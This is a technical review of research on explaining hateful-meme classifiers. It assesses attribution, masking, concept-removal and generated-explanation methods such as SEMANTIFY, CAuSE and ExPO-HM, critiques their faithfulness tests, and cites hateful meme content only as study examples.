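The participants who used integrated gradients were also the most confident, at about 77%. Such confidence is especially risky with memes, because a reader who knows the stereotype behind the police officer meme can easily read it into any map that highlights the child. But the classifier might have reacted to the child's age instead, and the map would look just as convincing.

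## What experiments on hateful memes found

Most of the scores in the earlier examples were invented to show how the methods work. Researchers have also studied real classifiers on real memes to see which input drives the predictions and whether a model picks up meaning that a meme only implies. Most of these studies used Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset and models released between 2019 and 2023.

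### Whether the picture or the words count for more

Hee, Lee and Chong (2022), in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, examined VisualBERT and ViLBERT, a 2019 model that processes image and text separately before combining them. They trained both on Facebook's memes, along with versions already trained on captioned photographs. For each of 500 test memes, they computed a gradient for every word and image region, which measures how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. They rescaled the gradients to make text and image comparable, then summed them separately for each.

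The image total was higher than the text total for all four models. The averages were 4.1 for the image and 3.2 for the text in the basic ViLBERT, and 7.7 and 3.0 in the basic VisualBERT. Hee and colleagues conclude that the image contributes more to the classification.

Much of the difference between the image and text totals could come from the number of units in each. Every picture had 100 regions, while the memes had 14 words on average. Hee and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may lead the models to rely on the image, but it also affects the measurement, because the image total has more terms. The average gradient was roughly three to six times larger per word than per region. The totals therefore don't show that removing the picture would change a prediction more than removing the text.

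Shapley values gave the opposite result for another model. *Text or Image?* adapted Parcalabescu and Frank's method to a late-fusion classifier that joins text features from RoBERTa with image features from ResNet. With about as many image patches as words, the text share averaged 83%. The share fell to 52% when the researchers added automatically generated captions to the text during training.

The researchers think the captions made the classifier focus more on the picture. But its F1 score on Facebook's memes also fell from 0.62 to about 0.49, so the lower share may simply mean that it had learned less from the text.

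The formula printed in the paper also adds signed scores, whereas Parcalabescu and Frank add absolute values. If the words score +0.5 in total and two patches score +0.4 and −0.3, the text share is 83% with signed scores but 42% with absolute values, because the patch scores partly cancel when signed.

The swap test in the same study supports the conclusion about text, at least for some training data. A classifier trained on Facebook's memes had an F1 score of 0.75 on memes with changed text and 0.43 on memes with a changed picture. One trained on memes about COVID-19 and US politics scored almost the same on both, at 0.45 and 0.42 respectively. The picture swaps exchanged one famous person for another, such as Adolf Hitler and Anne Frank, so a classifier that relied heavily on pictures but couldn't recognise faces would also fail this test.

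The two studies used different models, units and methods, any of which could explain their opposite results. Computing both measures for VisualBERT, with equal numbers of patches and words, would remove the differences in model and units.

### Slurs and false alarms

Hee and colleagues also looked for signs that VisualBERT connects slurs with the people they target. They used attention weights, which record how strongly one vector in the model draws on another. In a meme that calls a woman a "dishwasher", part of that word was strongly linked to seven image regions showing her. Another meme only alludes to a slur that accuses Muslim men of having sex with goats. Its words for the act and the animal were strongly linked to the men in the picture.

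Both examples are consistent with the model having learned the association, but the evidence is thin. The researchers examined two slurs and displayed the four attention heads that showed the links best. VisualBERT has 144 heads, and some of them might link almost any noun to the most prominent person. A fairer test would check whether the same heads also link harmless words to women. Even if the heads reliably linked only the slurs to women, that would not show that the link affected the model's output.

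In one false alarm, VisualBERT flagged a meme as hateful although it was labelled harmless. Its text was "I ordered a dishwasher and they sent me a sandwich maker". Integrated gradients gave "dishwasher" and "sandwich" high scores, and both words had strong attention links to a woman in the picture. Hee and colleagues infer that the model has learned to treat such words next to a woman as hateful. This is plausible, but the label is questionable because the text over a picture of a woman can easily be read as a sexist joke. Replacing the woman with a kitchen would test the inference.

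VisualBERT also flagged "goat meat is very popular in Islamic countries". The word "Islamic" had few links to the picture, so Hee and colleagues suspect a bias that comes from the text alone. A word score is enough to reveal this kind of error, as with "Mexican" in the previous section.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports similar errors in commercial moderation services tested on text without pictures. The researchers calculated SHAP values by replacing words with [MASK], then grouped similar words and averaged their scores. Words such as "gay" and "jews" contributed to false alarms by OpenAI's service, while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to missed hate speech. Averages over many sentences are better evidence of a bias than two memes. They can also hint at missed irony. For example, if "lucky" lowers the score of a sarcastic insult, the service has probably processed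 the word literally.

Similar problems affect newer models that generate answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a qualitative study, found oversensitivity to keywords and failure to detect coded hate among the errors of LLaVA-7B, Qwen-VL, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### Covering parts of misclassified memes

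In *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection*, Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues (2024) used masking to investigate errors more systematically. The study was published in 2025 at ICWSM, a social media research conference, as *Exploring the Limits of Zero Shot Vision Language Models*. They tested five open generative models without training them on labelled memes. The best result came from the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, when the prompt included a definition of hate and the meme's text, but its accuracy on a balanced sample of Facebook's memes was only 58.6%.

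The researchers collected 799 memes that this model misclassified, including 202 from Facebook's dataset. They used SLIC to divide each meme into 5 to 12 superpixels, covered one superpixel at a time with white, and reran the model. This resembles LIME with a very narrow kernel, except that they recorded only whether the classification changed, not by how much. The table lists the typical patterns they saw in Facebook's memes.

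| Original error | Covering some part corrected it | Covering no single part corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged a meme labelled harmless | People shown together with apes or goats, or text with swear words | Memes that seemed hateful after all, so the label was probably wrong |
| Missed a meme labelled hateful | Very small print, many objects or many colours | Implied hate, such as "sandwich maker" with a picture of a cheerful woman |

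The bottom right cell matters most for implicit cues. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the model lacked the reasoning needed to combine harmless-looking parts into a hateful message. The result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it. If a model fails to connect "sandwich maker" with the woman, covering either one can't supply the connection. Masking can reveal a part that misleads the model, but when no part does, an analyst learns little about what the model missed.

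The corrected errors are also uncertain because the researchers ran the model at a temperature of 1, a setting that makes answers partly random. If each rerun had a 10% chance of changing the answer, five reruns would produce at least one different answer for 41% of memes, and twelve reruns would do so for 72%. Running the model several times on the unaltered meme would show how often its answer changes without masking.

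The prompt also contained the meme's text, so covering a printed word in the image left a second copy in place unless the researchers altered the prompt too. An error caused by that word could then remain no matter where they placed the white patch.

Rizwan and colleagues also found some cases they could not interpret. Many memes about COVID-19 and US politics combined several pictures with long, small text, and the parts that corrected the answer followed no regular pattern. The probable labelling errors are useful to know about because some of a classifier's apparent false alarms on this dataset may be correct decisions. However, the researchers judged the labels after seeing the model's answers, which could have influenced them. A check by independent annotators who didn't know the answers would make the finding more convincing.

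### Keywords from outside the meme

In *SEMANTIFY* (2024), Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tried to supply what attributions leave out, so that an explanation of a racist meme would include words such as "racism" even if the meme didn't contain them. They built a classifier around the language model GPT-2. A small network makes a first prediction from CLIP's image and text vectors. GPT-2 then receives this prediction, a combined vector for the meme, the meme's text and an automatic caption, followed by the words "This meme is". They trained GPT-2 to continue with "offensive" or "normal".

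To find keywords, the method takes GPT-2's vocabulary through four filters:

1. **Likely continuations.** Keep the *K* words that GPT-2 considers most likely after "This meme is". The researchers tried values of *K* from 500 to 3,500.
2. **A small dot product with the gradient.** Let *e* be a word's vector and ∇*ŷ* the gradient of the prediction with respect to the meme's vector. Keep the word if |*e* · ∇*ŷ*| ≤ ε, with ε usually 0.1.
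3. **Similarity to the meme.** Use CLIP to compare each remaining word with the meme, and keep the 20 closest.
4. **The same prediction.** Have GPT-2 write a short text from each word, and drop the word if the word and text together lead the model to the other class. Keep the four most likely of the remaining words.

The second filter is the hardest to justify. *e* · ∇*ŷ* approximates how much the prediction changes if the meme's vector moves slightly towards the word. A value near zero means that this movement barely changes the prediction, which seems a poor reason to include the word in an explanation. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that such words add varied information and align with the gradient after a small optimisation step. Their proof assumes a strongly convex function, but neural networks generally aren't strongly convex. The filter improved the main test score for three of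 the four values of *K* and lowered it for the other.

That test measured simulatability with a second model, the simulator, in place of a person. The simulator tried to predict the classifier's output from the meme, the keywords or both. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) measures how much the keywords help a simulator that already has the meme, correcting for keywords that reveal the output by themselves. The table compares two attribution methods with the best version of *SEMANTIFY*.

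| Source of keywords | LAS | F1, meme only | F1, keywords only | F1, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.0024 | 79% | 65% | 79% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.052 | 79% | 59% | 79% |
| *SEMANTIFY*, best setting | 2.7 | 79% | 85% | 85% |

A perfect improvement would score 100 on the LAS scale, so 2.7 is a small gain even though it is about 50 times KernelSHAP's 0.052. It is also the best score among eleven settings. The version without the first two filters scored −0.9, worse than giving the simulator random keywords.

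The simulator's F1 was higher with the keywords than with the meme, and adding the meme to the keywords did not improve it further. This suggests that the keywords may help because they largely restate the prediction. GPT-2 receives the first prediction before it suggests any words, and the last filter removes words that lead to a different answer. The correction for leakage reduces this problem, but four words that roughly mean "offensive" could still help a simulator without revealing what the classifier used.

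KernelSHAP was also at a disadvantage because it can select only words from the input, which the simulator already has. Its keywords add only information about which words mattered, while *SEMANTIFY* can add new words. The comparison shows that new words help a simulator more, but it doesn't show that KernelSHAP's scores were unfaithful.

People also preferred *SEMANTIFY*'s keywords. Five raters scored 200 examples from 1 to 5. They gave *SEMANTIFY* 3.32 for relevance to the meme and 3.30 for coverage of its content, compared with 2.51 and 2.44 for integrated gradients. Three of the raters had co-written the paper, and nobody rated KernelSHAP's keywords. The ratings measure plausibility because the questions were about the meme rather than the classifier.

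Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also gave the keywords back to the model, and the probability of the predicted class rose in 86% of cases, by 0.06 on average. This result was likely because the last filter had already selected words that support the prediction.

The keywords were most useful for suggesting why the model made errors. The model flagged a joke about Hitler that was labelled harmless, and the keywords included "holocaust" and "hitler". The researchers attribute the error to Hitler's face, but integrated gradients selected "adolf" for the same meme, so his name in the text or caption may have mattered instead. For an offensive meme that the model missed, the keywords were "cats", "cat", "lunch" and "eat", which suggests that the model had detected the animal but not the racism. Here, an accurate list of visible things was more informative than naming the hidden theme would have been.

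*SEMANTIFY* can produce keywords because GPT-2 is part of its classifier. VisualBERT with an ordinary output layer does not generate text, so an analyst would have to attach a language model and train it. The keywords would describe this new system, and only indirectly the original one.

### Eighteen concepts inside VisualBERT

In *Seeing Through VisualBERT*, also from 2024, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues measured the effect of removing named concepts from a modified classifier's input. Three postgraduate students each listed themes in the training memes, and the researchers kept the list that CLIP scored as closest to the memes. Its 18 entries include "holocaust", "racism", "anti-muslim", "misogynistic" and "politics".

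Unlike the other entries, "funny" is nearly another name for the class "not offensive", because the annotators could see the training labels and had instructions to mark harmless memes as "funny".

The modified VisualBERT receives the meme together with a weighted sum of concept vectors, *L* = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ. Part of each weight *w*ᵢ depends on the meme's text. To remove concept *i*, the researchers set *w*ᵢ to zero, and they measure the concept's effect as the absolute change in the predicted probability. The meme usually contains enough information for a prediction, so they add adversarial training to discourage the model from using only the meme or only the concepts. They also adjust the concept vectors so that a removed concept, such as "nazism", can't be recovered from related ones, such as "holocaust".

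These changes make the concepts matter, but they also mean that the results describe a different model from the ordinary VisualBERT.

The researchers tested the model on 660 memes, where its F1 score was 70.4%. They scored the 18 concept vectors with six attribution methods and compared each method's ranking with a ranking by the effect of removing each concept. They also measured what share of the top five concepts annotators considered relevant (precision), and what share of the relevant concepts appeared in the top five (recall).

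| Ranking of the concepts | Correlation with removal effects (Spearman) | Precision in top five | Recall in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 1 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Plain gradients | 0.916 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.014 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Input × gradient | −0.002 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.002 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| DeepLIFT-SHAP | −0.005 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

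Bandyopadhyay and colleagues conclude that attribution methods do not guarantee causality, and that simple methods capture it better than complex ones. But the correlations could have at least two other explanations.

The first problem is the sign of the scores. Removal effects are absolute values, as are plain gradients by default in the software the researchers used, but the other methods give both positive and negative scores. Suppose three concepts change the output by −0.4, +0.2 and +0.1. The −0.4 comes first when ranked by absolute value but last when ranked from highest to lowest. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.5, even though both describe the same effects. If the researchers ranked the signed scores this way, correlations near zero would not show that the methods had missed the concepts' effects. Ranking the absolute values would settle whether they had.

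The second explanation is that the concepts enter the model as a weighted sum, so the gradient for a concept is roughly its weight times a gradient that all the concepts share. Plain gradients therefore rank the concepts mostly by the size of their weights, and setting a larger weight to zero also tends to have more effect. This design probably accounts for some of the correlation of 0.916, and plain gradients might do less well on pixels and words.

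The removal effects do no better in the comparison with human labels. None of the rankings was much better than guessing at identifying the themes that people saw in the memes. Picking five of the 18 concepts at random would find 5/18, or 0.28, of the relevant ones on average. The removal ranking had a recall of 0.26, and the best method, DeepLIFT-SHAP, had a recall of 0.31.

A low score here could mean that the model used the wrong concepts or that the rankings were inaccurate, and the labels can't show which. For one antisemitic meme, the concepts whose removal had the largest effect included "politics", "misogynistic" and "anti-muslim", while GradientSHAP ranked "holocaust", "genocide" and "racism" highly. The researchers conclude that the model was right for the wrong reason. But recall over the whole test set was so close to chance that a noisy removal ranking is at least as likely an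 explanation.

They also used the rankings to explain six errors. The model flagged a harmless meme containing the name "Mohammed" and ranked "anti-muslim" and "terrorism" among the top concepts. The researchers attribute this to bias in the dataset, where, by their count, about 47% of the memes are racist and 39% concern religion. They give the same explanation for a harmless meme showing a Black person, which the model also wrongly flagged. In a third false alarm, the word "jew" seems to have triggered concepts such as "genocide".

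One meme the model missed relied on a pun about the cartoon character SpongeBob. The researchers think the model lacked the background knowledge to understand the pun and that SpongeBob's smiling face may have added to the error. The model's top concepts for the meme were "indecency", "holocaust", "funny", "immigration" and "racism". None of these indicates a missed pun, so the explanation comes from people who understood the joke rather than from the concept scores. The bias explanations are easier to check, for instance by replacing "Mohammed" with another name and recording the new output.

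### Direct uses of LIME and SHAP

*SEMANTIFY* compares its keywords with KernelSHAP's, and the concept study includes two methods that combine SHAP with a model's internals. Neither paper's main comparison includes LIME or RISE. Tools such as the research toolkit *MATK* (2023) and the code collection *explainable-multimodal-classification* can apply LIME and SHAP to meme classifiers. But *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review, found that few researchers had used LIME and SHAP on models with several kinds of input.

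Most applications of these methods to memes are illustrations. *Exercise?* (2021) ran LIME on the picture and text of one meme that its classifier had correctly rated as positive. The words "SMILE" and "MORE" had the greatest effect. The result is sensible, but "smile" is openly positive, so the example doesn't test implied meaning.

*Explainable Multimodal Sentiment Analysis on Bengali Memes* (2024) explained an image classifier and a text classifier separately. LIME showed that the image classifier mostly used people's faces. A neutral and a negative meme in the paper shared the same picture and differed only in their captions, so the image classifier could not have learned the difference from the faces. LIME therefore helped to show that the classifier was using insufficient evidence. But because each explanation covered only one classifier, the maps could not show whether a combined model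 would connect the faces with the captions.

For sarcasm, *Multimodal Learning using Optimal Transport for Sarcasm and Humor Detection* (2021) gives an example video for which the model focused on the speaker's straight face and the word "privilege". The researchers take this as evidence that it detected the mismatch between them. However, they used Grad-CAM and attention weights, which score the face and the word separately. A model that had learned to associate either one with sarcasm could produce the same scores.

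The most thorough test of LIME on related content used text alone. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) tested explanations of classifiers for hate speech and for replies that oppose it. Removing the words that LIME ranked highest changed the output more than removing those chosen by integrated gradients or by GlobEnc, a method based on a model's internals. LIME also did better on most of the questions put to users, such as whether an explanation was understandable and sufficient. The explanations helped people predict the classifier's output but did not make them more confident in their predictions.

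These results are encouraging for LIME, although a test that removes words favours a method that also removes words. The results don't show how LIME would do on a meme whose picture reverses the meaning of its text. The study also doesn't report separate results for implied and open hate, which would be a simple way to check whether LIME works less well when the meaning is indirect.

Evidence on misinformation is weaker. *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability* (2025) compared LIME and SHAP on a text classifier. SHAP tended to give more weight to words that recur in false stories, such as "hoax", and LIME to words that mattered in a particular case, such as "microchip". The paper presents the overlap between the methods as support for the reliability of the classifier's decisions. But both methods can highlight "hoax" even if the classifier would also flag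 an accurate article that exposes a hoax.

*An Under-Explored Application for Explainable Multimodal Misogyny Detection in code-mixed Hindi-English* (Yadav, Kaushik and Mc Daid, 2026) presents a system that classifies memes in a mixture of Hindi and English and offers LIME and SHAP explanations for the picture and the text separately. One test meme is a good example of an implicit cue. In it, a man's family boasts that they were too modern to take a dowry, then complains that the wife took half the property in the divorce. To see the misogyny, a reader has to know about dowries and recognise the stereotype of a greedy wife, which the meme never states.

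In the study, six doctoral students rated the system's usability, not the accuracy of its explanations. They rated it as stimulating and fairly clear but gave it the lowest marks for dependability. The researchers also collected feedback on the explanations but left the analysis for later work. One direct test would be to replace the dowry with an ordinary wedding present and check whether the output and the word scores change.

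Another option is to put the implied meaning into the input before explaining the prediction. In *Demystifying Hateful Content*, Hee and Lee (2025) had a generative model write three sentences about each meme's message and possible prejudice, without telling it the correct label. Their classifier, IntMeme, encodes this interpretation separately from the meme and uses both. As with the captions in TRACE, an analyst could then score words that appear nowhere in the meme, such as "stereotype". A high score would not show that the interpretation was right. Hee and Lee kept the original meme as a second input partly because generated interpretations can be misleading.

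## Explanations in words as an alternative

An explanation in words can state what patch and word scores cannot express, such as "Skunks stink, so praising the smell is an insult." This sentence correctly explains the skunk meme, but it explains a classifier's decision only if the classifier's output depends on skunks being smelly.

A generative model used to explain another model's decision may not make the same decision itself. When Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prompted two such models, LLaVA and PaLiGemma, in place of a meme classifier, the models' predictions matched the classifier's with an F1 score of only 46–58%, rising to about 72% after fine-tuning. Many of the models' explanations therefore justified a prediction that the classifier hadn't made.

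Researchers have tried to connect written explanations more closely to the classifier's decision. One approach gives the language model access to the classifier's internal state, and another uses the same system to produce both the explanation and the label.

### How CAuSE works

CAuSE, published in December 2025, takes the first approach. It explains a classifier whose weights stay frozen. As described at the start, the classifier's encoder turns a meme into a joint vector *c*, and its output layer turns *c* into class probabilities. CAuSE adds four components:

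1. A small network converts *c* into a form that the language model GPT-2 can accept as its first token.
2. GPT-2 writes an explanation from that token. It doesn't receive the meme itself.
3. An aggregator adds up GPT-2's scores for every item in its vocabulary across all positions in the explanation, and converts the totals into a vector the same size as *c*.
4. A copy of the classifier's output layer turns this vector into class probabilities.

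Training minimises the sum of four losses. One trains GPT-2 to reproduce reference explanations, another penalises differences between the classifier's probabilities and the copy's, and a third keeps the copy's weights close to the original's.

The fourth loss uses interchange interventions. For example, the procedure runs the skunk meme through the classifier's output layer and records the activations of a random 20% of its neurons. It then runs the version with roses with those neurons set to the recorded values, which gives the output for a mixture of the two memes. It does the same in the copy, and training reduces the difference between the two results. The copy therefore learns to respond to internal changes as the original does, as well as to give the same answers on ordinary memes.

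After training, writing explanations requires only the small network and GPT-2. Unlike LIME, SHAP and RISE, CAuSE needs access to the classifier's internals, and developers must retrain it for each combination of classifier and dataset.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the explainer becomes a causal abstraction of the classifier, meaning that matching interventions on the two have matching effects. The proof requires that the first three components together return *c* unchanged. The researchers derive this property only for an idealised case with two neurons.

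Even if real networks met this condition, the theorem would not guarantee that the written reason was correct. The aggregator uses GPT-2's scores for about 50,000 vocabulary items, including those GPT-2 didn't output. Those scores could carry enough information to reproduce the classifier's output even if the sentence gave an unrelated reason.

### What the consistency score measures

To test faithfulness, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues introduce a score called Counterfactual Consistency via Multimodal Representation (CCMR). The calculation has four steps:

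1. For each test meme, find the most similar test meme that the classifier puts in a different class.
2. Search for a change *ν* to the first meme's joint vector such that the classifier's output layer assigns *c* + *ν* to that other class.
3. Give *c* + *ν* to the explainer and record the class it predicts.
4. Calculate the F1 score between the explainer's classes and the classifier's over the whole test set.

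The researchers search for a new vector because an explainer that only imitated the classifier on real memes could pass an easier test that used the second meme's own vector.

Some altered vectors lead GPT-2 to produce text that names no class. The composite score is therefore the harmonic mean of the CCMR, *a*, and the percentage of usable outputs, *b*, or 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). For VisualBERT on Facebook's Hateful Memes, *a* is 47.94 and *b* is 55.63, so the composite score is 51.50.

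The table compares full CAuSE with two simpler versions. MFB fuses CLIP's image and text vectors, FLAVA is an image-text model from 2022, and Qwen-VL is a generative model whose text output the researchers replaced with a classification layer.

| Classifier | Language-model training only | Plus matching the classifier's outputs | Full CAuSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with MFB | 18.16 | 10.53 | 52.65 |
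| VisualBERT | 38.85 | 40.69 | 51.50 |
| FLAVA | 4.45 | 45.23 | 25.06 |
| Qwen-VL | 55.43 | 65.56 | 66.02 |

Full CAuSE scored highest for three of the four classifiers, but its lead on Qwen-VL is negligible, especially since the experiments used only one random seed.

The results behind the composite score differ between FLAVA and CLIP. With FLAVA, full CAuSE was more consistent than the version without interchange training (49.68 against 34.97), but far fewer of its outputs were usable (16.76% against 64.00%). With CLIP, full CAuSE was less consistent than language-model training alone (55.40 against 83.00), and it had the higher composite score only because it named a class about five times as often.

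Full CAuSE's CCMR was between 47.94 and 55.40 for all four classifiers. An explainer that picked one of the two classes at random would score about 50 if the classes were equally common. The results are therefore weak evidence that the explainer follows the classifier when the classifier's internal state changes, even though the explainer agreed almost perfectly with every classifier except Qwen-VL on unaltered memes.

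A perfect CCMR would still not show that the reasons were right, because the score depends only on the class. "Offensive because it is racist" and "offensive because it is sexist" would count equally. Shuffling the training explanations among the offensive memes could demonstrate this, since every label would stay correct but most reasons would be wrong. If the CCMR hardly changed, it could not be measuring whether the reasons were faithful.

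### Plausible explanations and revealing ones

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues measure plausibility by comparing CAuSE's explanations with the reference explanations. They find a trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness, which is clearest on VQA-X, a set of questions about photographs with human-written explanations. For VisualBERT, language-model training alone gave a composite consistency score of 11.35, and full CAuSE raised it to 40.22. But BLEU-1, which measures how many words an explanation shares with the reference, fell from 0.57 to 0.33. On Hateful Memes, BLEU-1 fell only from 0.71 to 0.67.

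In one example, Qwen-VL answered "yes" to the question "Is a storm going on?" The version of CAuSE with language-model training alone generated the explanation "the answer is in the sky above the clouds", which resembles the human explanation. The full version generated "yes because it is black and white". This is a poor reason to believe in a storm, but it could be more useful to a developer because it suggests that the classifier treats a lack of colour as a sign of bad weather.

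The researchers did not check this by changing the photograph. A developer could add colour to the original and try a black-and-white photograph of a calm sky. If the coloured storm still got "yes" and the calm sky got "no", the explanation would be wrong. An implausible explanation may expose a shortcut, but it may also come from a badly trained language model.

Plausibility and faithfulness conflict only when the classifier relies on something other than the reasons people would give. If a classifier did flag the skunk meme because skunks stink, the most plausible explanation would also be the faithful one.

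Two annotators rated 150 explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they justified the classifier's prediction. Neither version did well: full CAuSE averaged 2.49, and the version with only language-model training averaged 2.29. The annotators could see the prediction but not what had caused it, so they could rate an explanation's quality but not whether it gave the actual cause.

The study uses LIME only to help an AI judge rank explanations from three versions of CAuSE. It doesn't compare CAuSE with LIME, SHAP or RISE as competing explanations. The judge received VisualBERT's prediction, LIME's most important words and image regions, and the three explanations. It ranked the explanations by how well they reflected the prediction and LIME's output, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. On Hateful Memes, full CAuSE averaged 1.08, against 0.98 for the version with language-model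 training alone and 0.93 for the remaining version. Equal rankings would have given each version 1 point, so full CAuSE matched LIME only slightly better than the others did. The test also assumes that LIME's scores were accurate.

### Where a named concept comes from

Facebook's dataset has no reference explanations, so Bandyopadhyay and colleagues had GPT-4o write them for the offensive memes. The prompt included each meme's text, an automatic caption and a list of things detected in the picture. Three master's students rated a sample of 200 explanations and found 49% highly relevant, 33% partially relevant and 18% not relevant.

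The students edited about half of the test set's explanations for offensive memes. The researchers also mention manual checks of the training explanations, but describe detailed editing only for the test set.

CAuSE learned from this text what an explanation of an offensive meme looks like. If GPT-4o often wrote about "harmful stereotypes", GPT-2 could learn to continue "offensive because" with that phrase, whether or not the classifier had detected a stereotype. The keywords from *SEMANTIFY* and the concepts in the VisualBERT study may also not reflect what the classifier detected, but CAuSE puts the borrowed idea in a complete sentence that sounds like a reason.

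The problem is worse for the classifier's mistakes. CAuSE trains on full explanations only for memes that the classifier got right. For the others, it learns to match only the prediction, so when it explains a false alarm, it has to rely on what it learned from explanations of correct decisions. For one harmless meme that the classifier flagged, CAuSE gave the explanation "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes". This names no stereotype and would fit almost any flagged meme, though Bandyopadhyay and colleagues consider it faithful and informative.

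CAuSE also has trouble with implicit cues. For an antisemitic meme that alludes to the Holocaust, it explained VisualBERT's decision by citing negative stereotypes about Muslims. For the CLIP classifier, it produced only "This meme is offensive." The researchers point out that neither the picture nor the text states the historical context.

The reference to Muslims misdescribes the meme, but it could still accurately describe VisualBERT's reasoning if the classifier doesn't distinguish between attacks on different religions. It could also be a phrase that GPT-2 learned from other explanations. A reader can't tell which from the sentence or its CCMR.

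### Systems that produce both the label and the explanation

*MemeIntel* (Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues, 2025) trained the generative model Llama-3.2 to give both a label and an explanation. GPT-4o wrote the training explanations from a prompt that included each meme's human-assigned label and an instruction not to change it. Training Llama first on labels alone, then on labels and explanations together, gave 79.9% accuracy on Hateful Memes, compared with 75.9% when it was trained on both from the start.

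Annotators rated 100 of the model's explanations for Hateful Memes and gave them 4.41 out of 5 for "faithfulness", which the guidelines define as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the assigned label. An annotator can judge that from the meme and the label without knowing what the model used to choose the label, so the rating is closer to what this reference calls plausibility.

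Later work still uses explanations written with the answer already known. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reuses the explanations from *MemeIntel*. For *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026), GPT-4o drafted short reasons from each post and its category, and people edited them. These are sensible ways to describe memes, but the descriptions are not evidence of how any classifier works.

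IntMeme, the system by Hee and Lee from the previous section, reached an AUC of 77.26% on Facebook's memes with its generated interpretations alone, 78.51% with the memes alone and 81.50% with both. Adding the interpretations to the memes helped on average, but this doesn't show how much any one decision depended on them.

Hee and Lee used LIME to score the words in two interpretations of memes. One of the memes shows a crowd with rainbow flags and calls the people in it mentally ill. The interpretation described this as a comment about mental illness in the community and did not identify the attack on LGBTQ people. IntMeme still flagged the meme correctly, and "mentally" and "ill" were among the influential words. If LIME's scores are accurate, the mistaken interpretation did affect the decision. In the skunk example, by contrast, the sentence explained the meme correctly but could be wrong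 about how the classifier reached its decision.

*ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains the generative model Qwen2.5-VL to write an explanation before giving its verdict. The model first learns a moderation policy that lists types of attack and protected groups. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, first on these detailed categories and later on a mixture that includes the simple question of whether a meme is hateful. It reached an F1 score of 81.1% on Hateful Memes, compared with 74.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

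Part of the reward depends on conditional decision entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its verdict *d* after receiving the meme *x* and writing the explanation *e*:

*H*(*d* | *e*, *x*) = −Σ *p*(*d* | *e*, *x*) log *p*(*d* | *e*, *x*).

A yes-or-no verdict has an entropy of 1 bit if the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and about 0.1 bits if it gives one answer 98.7%. Training rewards confident correct verdicts and penalises confident wrong ones. The average entropy fell to 0.03 with this training, compared with 0.26 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

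Mei and colleagues use low entropy as a sign of good reasoning, but it doesn't show that the verdict depended on the explanation. The model still has the meme as input when it gives its verdict, so entropy would be just as low if the model had chosen an answer from the picture and then written a reason to fit. The same applies to the finding that the verdict followed logically from the explanation in 100% of the cases people rated.

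GPT-4o mini scored the explanations by comparing them with human-written ones, and gave an average of 6.2 out of 10. Human raters gave the explanations 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness. Both scores measure quality, but GPT-4o mini also saw the model's verdict, so it may have scored the explanations partly on whether the label was correct.

ProKDA, the method introduced in *Learn Before You Judge*, first trains the model on background knowledge about the training memes, then separately trains it to answer only "yes" or "no", and finally gives it extra training on memes for which its confidence was low. The version based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for ordinary training on labels alone and 72.0% for training to explain before answering.

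But ProKDA's verdict and explanation come from separate runs of the same trained model, each with its own prompt. Sharing a model may make the explanation more relevant, but the detection prompt asks only for "yes" or "no", so the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. Human raters gave the explanations 3.67 out of 5 for soundness, compared with 2.14 for the original Qwen model. They judged how well the explanations matched the meme and a human reference.

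| System | Result on Hateful Memes | Human rating of the text | Test of whether the text affected the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemeIntel | 79.9% accuracy | 4.41 out of 5 for fit with the label | none |
| IntMeme | 71.5% accuracy | 3.21 out of 5 for accuracy about the meme | results with and without interpretations, and LIME on two memes |
| ExPO-HM | 81.1% F1 | 2.2 out of 4 for helpfulness | none |
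| ProKDA | 83.5% accuracy | 3.67 out of 5 for soundness | none |

The results in the table aren't a strict ranking, because *MemeIntel* used 2,000 test memes, IntMeme 500, and the other two 1,000. IntMeme's human rating also covers memes from two other datasets. ProKDA has the highest accuracy, but it missed memes with very indirect attacks. In one, the words "vegetable soup" appear over a picture of people with intellectual disabilities, and the insult depends on a second meaning of "vegetable".

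### Checking an explanation by changing the input

A written explanation is easier to test if it implies how the classifier would respond to a different meme. If the classifier flagged the skunk meme because skunks stink, its output should stay high when something else that stinks replaces the skunk, and fall when the replacement doesn't stink. The table shows invented outputs for two classifiers, one that has learned about smell and one that reacts to any animal next to a remark about the body.

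| Picture above "love the way you smell today" | Classifier that has learned about smell | Classifier that reacts to animals |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Skunk masked | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Roses | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overflowing rubbish bin | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Kitten | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Masking the skunk is a useful first check and shows that the animal mattered. If the output had stayed at 0.9, the sentence about skunks would be doubtful, unless something else in the meme supplied the same information. But both classifiers give the same result when the skunk is masked, and also on the benign confounder with roses. The rubbish bin and the kitten distinguish the classifiers because the two possible explanations predict different outputs in those two cases. An analyst should repeat the test with several smelly objects and several animals.

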